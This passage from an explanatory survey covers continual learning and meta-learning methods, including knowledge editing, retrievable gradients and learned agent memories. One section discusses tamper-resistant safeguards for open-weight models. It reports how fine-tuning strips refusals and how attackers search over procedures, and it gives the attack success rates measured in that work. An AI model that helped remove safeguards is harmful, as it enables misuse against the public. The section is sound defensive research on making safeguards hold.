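where E combines MEND's two terms and the sum runs over the last few edits. The factor μ gives older edits less weight. The method adds up these losses over the sequence and then adjusts the editor to reduce the total. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward, but the editor learns by gradient descent on the loss.

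The middle term measures whether earlier edits survive a new one, much like the third term in ACL's loss. MEND's loss has no such term, since it protects only unrelated answers. A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. They retrained MEND's editor before each new edit, so that it always matched the current model. After 8,000 facts from a question set had been edited in, the Llama model edited with MEND got none of them right, while the one edited with RLEdit got 89.4% right. An outdated editor therefore can't easily explain MEND's whole failure, although early edits may have damaged the model too badly for any later editor to help.

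In that test the facts arrived in 400 batches of 20. AlphaEdit, the best hand-designed method, scored 86.8% on the new facts, close to RLEdit, but 29.1% on unrelated questions, where RLEdit scored 44.8%. On another model, Mistral, AlphaEdit failed completely and RLEdit reached 71.1%. RLEdit took about 0.2 seconds per fact, including the editor's training, and AlphaEdit took about 6 seconds.

Editing one fact at a time is harder, because 8,000 facts then require 8,000 updates. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *HiEdit* and added a second network that chooses which layers to change for each fact. This network's reward is the result of editing the chosen layers minus the result of editing all of them. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy in per cent after the last edit.

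| Method | All edited facts | Earliest edits | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 36.6 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 75.2 | 48.4 |

HiEdit's advantage over RLEdit is almost entirely in retention. It edits only half of the layers, and the advantage depends on learning which ones to edit. When Wang and colleagues chose the same number of layers at random, accuracy stayed at 80 to 81% on the edited facts but fell to 30 to 34% on unrelated questions.

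The edited model scored higher on unrelated questions than the unedited one, even though the edits contained no information about those questions. It probably learned the expected form of the answers, and that gain could hide some forgetting. Results depend on the data. On deliberately false facts, scored strictly, HiEdit got 31.7% right and RLEdit 27.9%.

Li and colleagues test every fact only after the last edit, as does *UltraEdit* (2025), an editor that needs no training. These scores correspond to the last row of the accuracy matrix, so they would not show a temporary collapse. Wang and colleagues tracked general abilities during a run of 20,000 edits. With HiEdit, most scores were still close to the original model's after 10,000 edits, whereas with the other methods most fell sharply after 5,000.

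### An exact rule for repeated edits

Hand-designed editors have improved as well. Many of them treat a layer as a lookup table that turns a key, the layer's input for a subject such as "United States", into a value that leads to the right answer. They choose the weights that minimise

λ₁ × (squared error on the new pairs) + λ₂ × (squared error on the old pairs),

where each pair is a key and its value. This problem has an exact solution when all the edits are available together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that such batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts, while two hand-designed editors that took the facts in sequence, including AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000.

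They then derived a sequential rule that gives the same weights as batch editing after every step. Besides the original and current weights, it stores one matrix, the weighted sum of k ⊗ k over all old and new keys k. That matrix stays the same size however many edits arrive. With A's and B's inputs as keys in the two-weight network, the sum is

(1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

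and the rule arrives at (0, 2) in either order. The off-diagonal entries hold the information that EWC leaves out. Like GeMCL's running averages, the rule has nothing to forget, because its stored numbers summarise all the pairs exactly.

Liu and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that partly account for them, and doesn't grow for the exact rule. These guarantees apply to the layer's lookup table, and rounding errors can still build up in practice. The model's other abilities are protected only to the extent that the stored old keys represent them.

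In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. To preserve those directions, they added a filter to existing editing methods, and they report that it helps in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

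Another option is to keep edits out of the main weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes entries in a separate memory that the model looks up by short sequences of words. It uses an importance penalty to discourage large changes to frequently used entries. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests.

### Gradients that apply for one question

New knowledge often comes as whole documents instead of single facts. A company can continue training its model on them, but each document changes the same weights. It can also search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged but makes the prompt longer. *Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a gradient for each passage, applying it when a question needs it, and undoing the change afterwards.

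A raw gradient isn't much use for this. It trains the model to reproduce a passage's wording, and in their tests, applying raw gradients gave worse answers than using no documents at all. Su and colleagues therefore use an outer loop to make these gradients useful for answering questions. They freeze the main weights and add an adapter with weights θ. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient g_C(θ) of the ordinary next-token loss on each passage C.
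2. Add up the gradients and take one step, which gives θ′ = θ − α × Σ g_C(θ).
3. Ask a question about the passages without including them in the prompt, and measure the loss on the answer.
4. Work backwards through the step, and change θ and α to reduce that loss.

In full, the outer loop searches for the θ and α that minimise

average of −log p(answer | question, θ − α × Σ g_C(θ)).

α contains one step size for each matrix in the adapter. Since θ affects every g_C, the outer loop can change what a passage's gradient does without changing how the model calculates it. OML's encoder similarly made plain gradient descent work better without altering the update rule.

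After meta-training, θ and α stay fixed. The system calculates and stores a gradient for each passage of up to 200 tokens, without needing any questions about the passage. When a user asks a question, a text search finds three passages, the system applies their gradients to the adapter, and the model answers. The adapter then returns to θ.

The outer objective contains no old task, so it doesn't train for retention. Retention comes from a fixed rule that undoes every update. In the two-weight network, this would mean keeping the weights at (1, 1), storing the change (−1, 0) for B, and applying it only to B's input. Both answers would then be right if the search correctly recognised B's input.

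Su and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes on nine sets of questions about general knowledge, law and medicine. The table shows average scores, which combine accuracy with a measure of word overlap.

| Method | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 31.4 | 44.2 | 50.3 |
| Continued training on documents | 29.6 | 40.9 | 48.2 |
| Passages in the prompt | 41.5 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
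| Fine-tuned on questions, no documents | 51.4 | 53.5 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned on questions, passages in the prompt | 53.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Retrievable gradients | 59.2 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Retrievable gradients and passages | 63.4 | 66.0 | 67.3 |

For the largest model, retrievable gradients added 14 points to the score without documents. But meta-training used practice questions from the same collections, and ordinary fine-tuning on such questions added 8.5 points without any documents. The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned model given passages in its prompt, which scored 3 points lower than retrievable gradients. Replacing the stored gradients with randomly chosen ones removed most of the benefit, so the stored gradients do contain information about their documents.

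In a separate test, the researchers added up to 10,000 documents. With continued training, the average score on three sets of questions rose from 30.7 after 2,500 documents to 31.9 after 7,500, then fell to 27.8 after 10,000. With retrievable gradients, it rose steadily from 37.7 to 44.1. Scores rose because a larger collection was more likely to include the passage a question needed. The fall under continued training is evidence of interference, though the test covered only question answering, not abilities such as programming.

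Undoing the updates doesn't solve every problem. It returns the adapter to its meta-trained starting point θ, which differs from the original model. When Su and colleagues trained θ on general questions and then used it with medical documents, the 3-billion-weight model's medical score fell from 59.7 to 45.5. Further meta-training on medical questions raised it to 61.7. Gradients can also interfere within a single question. Using three passages worked better than using one, but adding more eventually made answers worse.

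The method needs labelled questions for meta-training. It also needs a few hundred kilobytes of storage per passage, even for the smallest model, so a million passages would take hundreds of gigabytes. Applying the gradients adds only 6 to 15 milliseconds per question.

### An outer loop that writes a memory

An outer loop can also design a memory outside the model without changing the model's weights. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, often have such a memory, a program that stores past experience and adds the relevant parts to the model's prompt. People usually write these programs, but in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had a language model write them. Their method, ALMA, applies the idea behind ANML, which Clune also worked on, to program code.

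Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Select up to five earlier designs from an archive, favouring those that did well but haven't come up often.
2. Have GPT-5 study their code and test results and write new designs.
3. Let an agent attempt a set of practice tasks, and store its experience using each new design.
4. Freeze the memory, measure the agent's success on other tasks, and add the design and its score to the archive.

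This loop uses no gradients, since a program's text cannot be differentiated in the usual way. Eleven rounds produced 43 designs for each of four text-based games, and the researchers kept the best one for each game.

With a small model, GPT-5-nano, agents succeeded on 6.1% of new tasks without a memory, 8.6% with the best hand-designed memory and 12.3% with ALMA's. The same designs also helped a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, raising its score from 41.1% without a memory to 48.6% with the hand-designed one and 53.9% with ALMA's. On the puzzle game Baba Is AI, however, GPT-5-mini scored 38.0% with one hand-designed memory and only 33.3% with ALMA's. ALMA also had the advantage of practice on each game before the test, whereas the hand-designed memories were the same for all four games.

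People can read the resulting programs, unlike the rule that ACL learned. The best design for household tasks recorded where objects were in relation to each other, while the best one for Baba Is AI built up a library of strategies. On the household tasks, the stronger model succeeded 87.1% of the time with the memory found by the broader search, but only 77.1% with the one found by always building on the highest-scoring design.

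A memory scores higher when it helps with later tasks, but the search never returns to an old kind of task after the agent has learned a new one. Xiong and colleagues tested whether a memory could adapt when the household tasks changed, and the agent reached 84.1% success on the new tasks. This result shows plasticity, not retention. The model's weights stay fixed, so any forgetting would have to come from what the program discards or fails to find.

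### Training safeguards to survive later training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can weaken those refusals by accident, as happened in Joshi and colleagues' runs with large steps. Some people also want to remove the safeguards deliberately from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put this later training into the inner loop. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard and looks for weights θ that minimise

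λ₁ × average over simulated trainers of L_safety(T(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ),

where T(θ) is the model after a simulated trainer has fine-tuned it. The first term measures safety after that fine-tuning. The second protects ordinary abilities in the model as released, by combining the usual loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes to the model's internal activity.

Each simulated trainer takes 64 steps. To avoid backpropagating through them, the method computes the safety gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it directly to θ, the same kind of shortcut Spigler uses. The outer loop searches for a starting point from which a particular kind of training fails, whereas most meta-learning tries to make later training succeed.

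The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. When it rewarded a high loss for the simulated trainer, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the trainer recovered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded uncertainty in the model's predictions, and this eventually held back the simulated trainers throughout their runs.

The tests used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The first three columns of figures give average accuracy on these questions after up to 26 kinds of later fine-tuning, so lower is safer. The last column shows accuracy on harmless subjects before that fine-tuning, first without a safeguard and then with TAR.

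| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method | TAR | Harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In these tests, TAR resisted later training far better than earlier methods, but it lost an average of 10.6 points on harmless subjects. Its results on refusals were much weaker. After later fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Even before that fine-tuning, the TAR model had a lower conversation score, 6.3 compared with 8.1.

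The averages may also overstate the protection. An average is a sensible measure of accidental damage, but someone who wants to remove a safeguard can try several procedures and keep the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection varied and was weaker against some procedures unlike those in meta-training. They expected that further training could repair such gaps, but developers would have to find them first.

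Later evaluations are less encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences built in during safety training largely failed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, and it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

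### When the later trainer does not cooperate

Lasting safeguards are harder to train than editors or retrievable gradients because they have to withstand updates whose data, step sizes and methods someone else chooses after the developer has released the weights. The people who train an editor usually also decide how to apply it, and they can stop if it starts to damage the model. Retrievable gradients use the same kind of step during meta-training and afterwards.

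TAR minimises an average over procedures that the developer thought to simulate. Protection against a determined opponent would require a low worst case:

minimise over θ the maximum over procedures T of L_safety(T(θ)).

No one can list every procedure T, so meta-training covers only a sample. Ordinary meta-overfitting causes trouble when a new task happens to differ from the practice tasks, but here someone has a reason to look for a procedure that differs from those in the sample.

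Another limit is that no starting weights in the two-weight network can prevent a later trainer from using gradient descent to get a chosen answer to a nonzero input, given a suitable step size and enough steps. A large network's loss is more complicated, so some starting weights may delay some training procedures for a long time. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore aim to resist an opponent with limited computing power, since anyone with enough to carry out a large share of the original training could build a model without safeguards.

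Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that refusals may fail and trains a model so that, if someone removes them, its answers to hazardous requests tend to contain serious errors. Across eight models, 51 to 90% of such answers had a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Some correct information still got through, and Russinovich tested the method mainly against people who cannot independently check the answers.

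Accidental damage is easier to deal with, because a company that controls the fine-tuning can treat refusals like any other old ability and test them before anyone uses the model.

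## The case for learned over designed methods, premise by premise

When Beaulieu and colleagues introduced ANML, they also argued generally for learning methods for reducing forgetting instead of designing them. They wrote that hand-designed parts of machine learning systems tend to be replaced by learned ones once there is enough data and computation. They also advised researchers to "optimize directly for what we want" rather than for something that might produce it, such as sparse features. On this view, researchers who want a network that learns without forgetting should make learning without forgetting the outer objective.

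Jeff Clune, who worked on ANML, had already made the same case for AI as a whole. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) lists dozens of building blocks that researchers invent one at a time, including convolution, replay and remedies for forgetting, and calls combining them all by hand Herculean. Clune proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it trains in. ANML tries to learn the second of these, the learning algorithm. Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than hand-built systems to reach human-level AI first, though with high uncertainty, and expected hand-built systems to do better in the near to middle term.

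### Have learned parts replaced designed ones?

Computer vision is Clune's clearest example. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand. Then they designed features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained the whole system, features included, and it worked better on a wider range of tasks. Clune also pointed to architecture search, in which an algorithm tries out network designs. A network found this way held the ImageNet record at the time. Xiong and colleagues begin their paper on memories for AI agents with the same history, and their learned memories beat the hand-designed ones on average.

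These examples are real, but they include only successes. Every large language model discussed in earlier sections is a transformer, an architecture that people designed, and was trained with a hand-designed optimiser. ANML itself is partly evidence for designed methods. Frati and colleagues found that its learned gates were unnecessary and that much of the benefit came from resetting weights, a step that a person had chosen.

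The claim is also hard to test because it is conditional on having enough data and computation, and anyone can blame a failure on too little of either. Clune's other reason is that evolution, a very simple outer loop, produced the human mind. That shows such a search can succeed, but not how much computation it needs to produce a useful result, and Clune calls the amount evolution used unfathomable.

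### What penalties and outer loops have in common

EWC's penalty is a proxy for the loss on old tasks, but a proxy can be accurate. Near the old solution θ_A, where A's loss is lowest,

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + ½ × (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, also called its curvature or Hessian. EWC estimates the diagonal of H. In the two-weight network, a penalty with the full matrix equals A's loss exactly, so the proxy and the goal are the same.

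Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Continual Learning Revisited*, argue that an outer loop estimates this matrix too. They first show that, close to the old solution, training with a penalty approximately follows the rule

new θ = θ − α × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the new loss).

Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shortens the step in directions where the old loss curves steeply and lengthens it where the old loss is flat. A's loss is completely flat along (−1, +1), so its H has no inverse until we add a tiny constant to the diagonal. With B's gradient, (1, 0), the step then points almost exactly along (−1, +1), towards the shared solution. With EWC's diagonal, both importances are 1, so the step is the ordinary gradient step, along (−1, 0).

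La-MAML gets its information about H from a trial step. At (1, 1), a trial step on B with a step size of 0.1 leads to (0.9, 1). The gradient of A's loss was zero before the step and is (−0.1, −0.1) after it. Since all four entries of H are 1, this is exactly

H × (−0.1, 0) = (−0.1, −0.1).

The second −0.1 comes from an off-diagonal entry, which EWC would leave out. Wu and colleagues prove that the outer loop's update approximately follows the same rule as a penalty when there is one trial step, the step size is small and the weights are near a solution to all the tasks. The H in the outer loop's update comes from the current batch and the stored examples.

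On this account, the methods differ in how good their estimates are. EWC calculates H at the end of each task and never updates it, so the estimate gets worse as the weights change. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (2025), which covers models that must also delete knowledge on request, makes the same objection to fixed estimates. La-MAML's estimate is always current, but it depends on a small random sample that may contain nothing from some old tasks.

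Wu and colleagues therefore developed variance-reduced meta-continual learning (VR-MCL), which steadies the outer gradient:

corrected gradient = current gradient + r × (previous corrected gradient − gradient of the current examples at the previous weights),

with r = 0.25. They tested it in the class-incremental setting, with one pass through the data and 1,000 stored examples for the methods that use them. Final accuracies are in per cent.

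| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Online EWC | 17.1 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Plain replay | 43.8 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| La-MAML | 33.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Outer loop with larger replay batches | 55.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| VR-MCL | 56.5 | 19.5 | 13.3 |

Plain replay doesn't use curvature, yet it beat La-MAML on all three datasets, so a better estimate of H can't be the main reason these methods differ. Noise clearly matters, since enlarging the replay batches alone brought the outer loop to within 1.5 points of VR-MCL, which is inside the margin of error. Larger batches would presumably help plain replay too.

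The shared rule also describes only small steps near the old solution. If we apply it repeatedly with EWC's diagonal, the two-weight network ends at (0, 1) and forgets A, as it does under plain training, because the rule contains no pull back towards the old weights. Real EWC has this pull and stops at (0.5, 1).

Some methods combine learned and designed approaches. *Efficient Meta-Learning for Continual Learning with Taylor Expansion Approximation* (2022) adds an importance penalty to La-MAML's trial steps and avoids calculating second derivatives.

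### When replay plus a penalty resembles meta-learning

*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) compares the updates of a hand-designed method with those of a meta-learner. The hand-designed method combines generated replay with an EWC-style penalty that uses a rank-1 Fisher matrix. The meta-learner is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for starting weights that perform well on a task after one gradient step on it.

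Let δ be the distance from the old solution, θ − θ_A, and let the Fisher matrix F stand in for H. The gradient of A's loss is then approximately Fδ. Replay with weight β contributes β × Fδ and a penalty of strength λ contributes λ × Fδ, so the part of the update that protects A is

(β + λ) × Fδ.

MAML takes a trial step of size α on A and works backwards through it. Near the old solution, its gradient is approximately

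(I − αF) × Fδ = Fδ − αF²δ,

where I is the identity matrix. For a rank-1 matrix of size ρ, F² equals ρF, which leaves (1 − αρ) × Fδ. The two updates therefore point in the same direction as long as αρ is below 1. In the two-weight network ρ is 2, and at (0.5, 1) both updates raise w₁ and w₂ by equal amounts.

The algebra proves less than the paper's title suggests. Replay alone and the penalty alone also give multiples of Fδ, so each would count as an implicit meta-learner. And MAML optimises performance on A after more training on A, so it rewards fast relearning rather than retention.

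The penalty mainly helps by keeping the weights where the approximations hold. In a robot-control model with 83 million weights, it kept them about 7.5 times closer to the first task's solution, along the protected direction, than replay alone did. On the replay stream, the cosine similarity between the method's old-task update and the exact MAML gradient averaged 0.83, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers instead measured MAML's gradient on real examples of the old tasks, its similarity to the replay gradient was 0.55 over the first three tasks and 0.28 over the last three.

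The comparison covered ten robot tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window, and generating images from ten groups of 50 classes. The image score measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Robot success (%) | Robot forgetting (points) | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 17.9 | 73.0 | 86.2 |
| EWC | 17.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Replay | 85.3 | 8.2 | 53.4 |
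| VR-MCL | 77.9 | 11.7 | 142.2 |
| Replay and penalty | 88.3 | 4.4 | 44.5 |

Replay accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the robot tasks. Adding the penalty gained 3 points at its best strength, λ = 12, but at strengths of 5 and 20 the combination did slightly worse than replay alone. The penalty helped more with recovery late in the sequence. When training moved on to the tenth task, the combination returned success on the first task to 90% of its original level within 2 updates, compared with 8,000 for replay alone. After earlier switches, the two methods recovered about equally fast.

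VR-MCL, which has an explicit outer loop, performed worse than plain replay on both problems. Wang and colleagues ran it without second derivatives because including them would have cut training speed to about a fifth. The comparison may therefore understate what VR-MCL can do. They think it failed on images because imperfect replay distorted both the trial step and the outer loss.

### The outer objective is a proxy too

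Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledge that ANML's outer loss only approximates the one they want. It covers 20 updates on one class instead of 9,000 updates on 600 classes, and it tests old knowledge on all the meta-training classes instead of only those the network has already seen.

A small error in this approximation can grow over a long sequence. If each new class destroys 0.1% of what a network still retains about its first class, the network keeps about 55% after 599 more classes. At 0.2%, it keeps only about 30%. ANML would have to detect the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% from 64 random images, where one wrong answer changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 20,000 rounds makes this easier, but it can't reveal damage that appears only after many classes.

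Adapting to longer sequences still required some manual tuning. Beaulieu and colleagues searched for a new step size at each sequence length they tested, from 10 classes to 600. Meta-training on short sequences can also produce the wrong balance between retaining old knowledge and learning new tasks. When the version of ACL meta-trained on two tasks was run on four, it kept its old knowledge but lost much of its ability to learn.

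Clune points out that meta-learning shifts the researcher's work from designing algorithms to designing training tasks, and hopes to automate that as well. In the same paper, Clune warns about optimising directly for very ambitious goals. Selecting bacteria by their scores on IQ tests would never produce intelligence, because the scores give no signal until something far more capable exists. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune expects direct optimisation to work better when the learner is already fairly close to the goal.

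Optimising for what we want may not be enough on its own. ANML's outer loss measured the right thing, but it gave a useful signal only with a hand-designed step, the resets. Without them, ANML did no better than ordinary pretraining on the 600-character test. Still, including retention in the objective can be essential. When Irie and colleagues removed the term that rewarded remembering the first task, ACL forgot that task almost completely.

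### A pretrained network and a simple classifier

A less compute-intensive approach is to freeze a network already trained on a large collection of images and fit a simple classifier to its features. The simplest classifier, nearest class mean, stores the average features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. As with GeMCL, the order of the data doesn't affect the averages, but this method needs no outer loop.

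*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared DSDM, a dedicated continual learning method, with nearest class mean, a simple method based on class averages. Both used features from the same ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet. Nearest class mean did slightly better on CIFAR-10, worse on CIFAR-100 and significantly better on CORe50.

Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, uses more of the information in the features. It needs only two running sums, where φ is an example's list of features and y is its target:

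G = Σ φφᵀ, C = Σ φy, and weights = (G + κI)⁻¹ C.

The constant κ is small. G and C don't depend on the order of the data, and neither does the sum that Liu and colleagues store when they edit language models.

*Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) passes the pretrained features through a random projection, which multiplies them by a matrix of random numbers, and then updates its classifier by recursive ridge regression. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025), an earlier method called RanPAC uses such projections to create more features, so that classes are easier to separate. The extra features use more memory. With 10,000 of them, G has 100 million entries, or about 400 megabytes at four bytes each.

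*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) fits logistic regression, another simple classifier, to frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It keeps a compact memory in place of the old data. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (October 2026) used frozen features to check the value of meta-training. Its baseline replaces the paper's meta-trained feature extractor with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and passes the features to TabPFN, a classifier that needs no gradient training. The baseline refits TabPFN to the examples in memory at each evaluation.

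Meta-training is worth doing only if it beats baselines like these. With GeMCL's class averages, it beat them by a much smaller margin on photographs than on Omniglot.

Frozen features can't adapt to new tasks. Good results with them on CIFAR-100 also partly reflect what the network had already learned, since many of the dataset's everyday animals and objects are similar to those in ImageNet. For graphs, such as networks of linked documents, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* notes that using frozen pretrained features isn't currently feasible, because it is hard to obtain a pretrained model that accepts graphs with different kinds of input.

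This rival approach also complicates Clune's historical argument. It combines learned features with a designed classifier, so the fact that learned vision features replaced hand-designed ones supports this approach at least as well as it supports meta-learning for retention.

### Can any learner avoid forgetting altogether?

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what it would take to guarantee that a learner never forgets. In their framework, a set of weights either passes or fails on each task. A learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks drawn from an allowed collection, its weights after each new task pass on every task so far. In the two-weight network, the weights that pass on A form one line and those that pass on B form another, so an optimal learner must end where the lines cross.

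The result about memory follows because the learner can't predict the next task. After A, the target for the input (1, 0) could be 0, 3, or any other number, and each target requires a different point on A's line. The learner therefore has to be able to reconstruct the whole line, and remembering only the current point, (1, 1), isn't enough.

Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More precisely, they group together weights that no allowed task can distinguish. The learner must be able to recover at least one member of every group that earlier tasks have not ruled out. Perfect memory doesn't always require storing all the data, since A's line takes three numbers to describe. For linear models that must fit every example exactly, the sums G and C are enough for any number of tasks. Deep networks have no known summary of this kind.

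The theorem helps explain why replay usually beats penalties. Stored examples let the learner approximately reconstruct the set of weights that still work on earlier tasks. A penalty replaces that set with an ellipse around one solution, which is a strong assumption about where the next task's solutions will lie.

The other theorem states that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of passing weights can take complicated enough shapes, for example if they can be any polytope (a shape with flat sides). No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Knoblauch and colleagues' example is a linear model whose error on every example must stay below a limit. But a learner that stored all of those limits could quickly find weights that satisfy them by linear programming, so flat-sided shapes alone don't make the problem hard in this example. Hardness is more plausible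 for neural networks, whose sets of good weights are far more irregular. Yet fitting a neural network to even one dataset is NP-hard in the worst case, and gradient descent usually finds good enough weights.

Both theorems concern guarantees that must hold however the tasks are related, and both assume that some setting of the weights passes every task. A meta-trained learner needs to do well only on sequences like those it will meet, which can reduce what it has to remember. For example, if task A has the features (0, 1) and task B has (1, 0), A determines only w₂. If all later tasks involve only w₁, the learner needs to remember only the current value of w₂ to retain A. If a later task does involve w₂, A is no longer protected.

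In *Formalizing the Generalization-Forgetting Trade-Off in Continual Learning*, Krishnan and Balaprakash (2021) take a weighted sum of the losses on all tasks over the learner's lifetime. They show that equal performance on an unlimited number of tasks can't be guaranteed, so some tasks must count for more than others. If every task leaves a loss of 0.01 and all count equally, the total grows without limit. If each task counts 5% less than the one after it, the total stays below 0.2. Online EWC fades old importances in the same way. However, a growing total doesn't mean that the network gets worse at any task, since the loss on each task in this example is still 0.01.

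Krishnan and Balaprakash then describe learning a new task as a two-player game. One player raises the cost by changing the task's inputs to make it differ as much as possible from earlier tasks, and the other adjusts the weights to lower the cost. They prove that a point exists where neither player can gain by a small move, and that alternating gradient steps lead there. The result holds separately for each task and only near the current solution, so it guarantees a balance between the players but not low forgetting. Their method based on the game matched or outperformed EWC and Meta-Experience Replay on standard benchmarks.

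### What each approach costs

Working backwards through many updates quickly becomes impractical. At four bytes per weight, one copy of Wang and colleagues' robot model takes a third of a gigabyte. Storing the weights from 20 updates would take about 7 gigabytes, and from 9,000 updates 3 terabytes, not counting the layers' activations. Even with one trial step and no second derivatives, VR-MCL needed about 41 hours on the robot tasks, compared with 22 for replay, 29 for EWC and 31 for replay with the penalty.

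Learned methods also need more checking. Xiong and colleagues warn that learned components may behave in ways nobody intended. They used an isolated environment to run every memory program their system wrote, and people inspected the programs for harmful actions. The inspection was possible because the programs were readable code, unlike ACL's learned rule.

| Approach | Data needed before the first task | Extra computation and memory | Stored old examples | Main settings to tune | Ease of inspection |
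|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None | An importance and an old value for each weight | None | Penalty strength | High, since the formula is known |
| Replay | None | Old examples in each batch | Yes, or a model that generates them | Size of the store, share of each batch | High, since people can look at the examples |
| Pretrained features with a simple classifier | A pretrained network | Running averages or sums | Usually none | Choice of network, κ | High for the classifier, low for the features |
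| OML and ANML | Hundreds of similar classes | Working backwards through 5 to 20 updates at a time in meta-training | None after meta-training | Inner and outer step sizes, which layers learn | Low, though researchers can measure sparsity |
| La-MAML and VR-MCL | None | Trial steps throughout training | Yes | Step sizes, number of trial steps, size of the store | Moderate |
| ACL | Many varied task sequences | Working backwards through whole sequences in meta-training | None after meta-training | Length and variety of the practice sequences | Very low |
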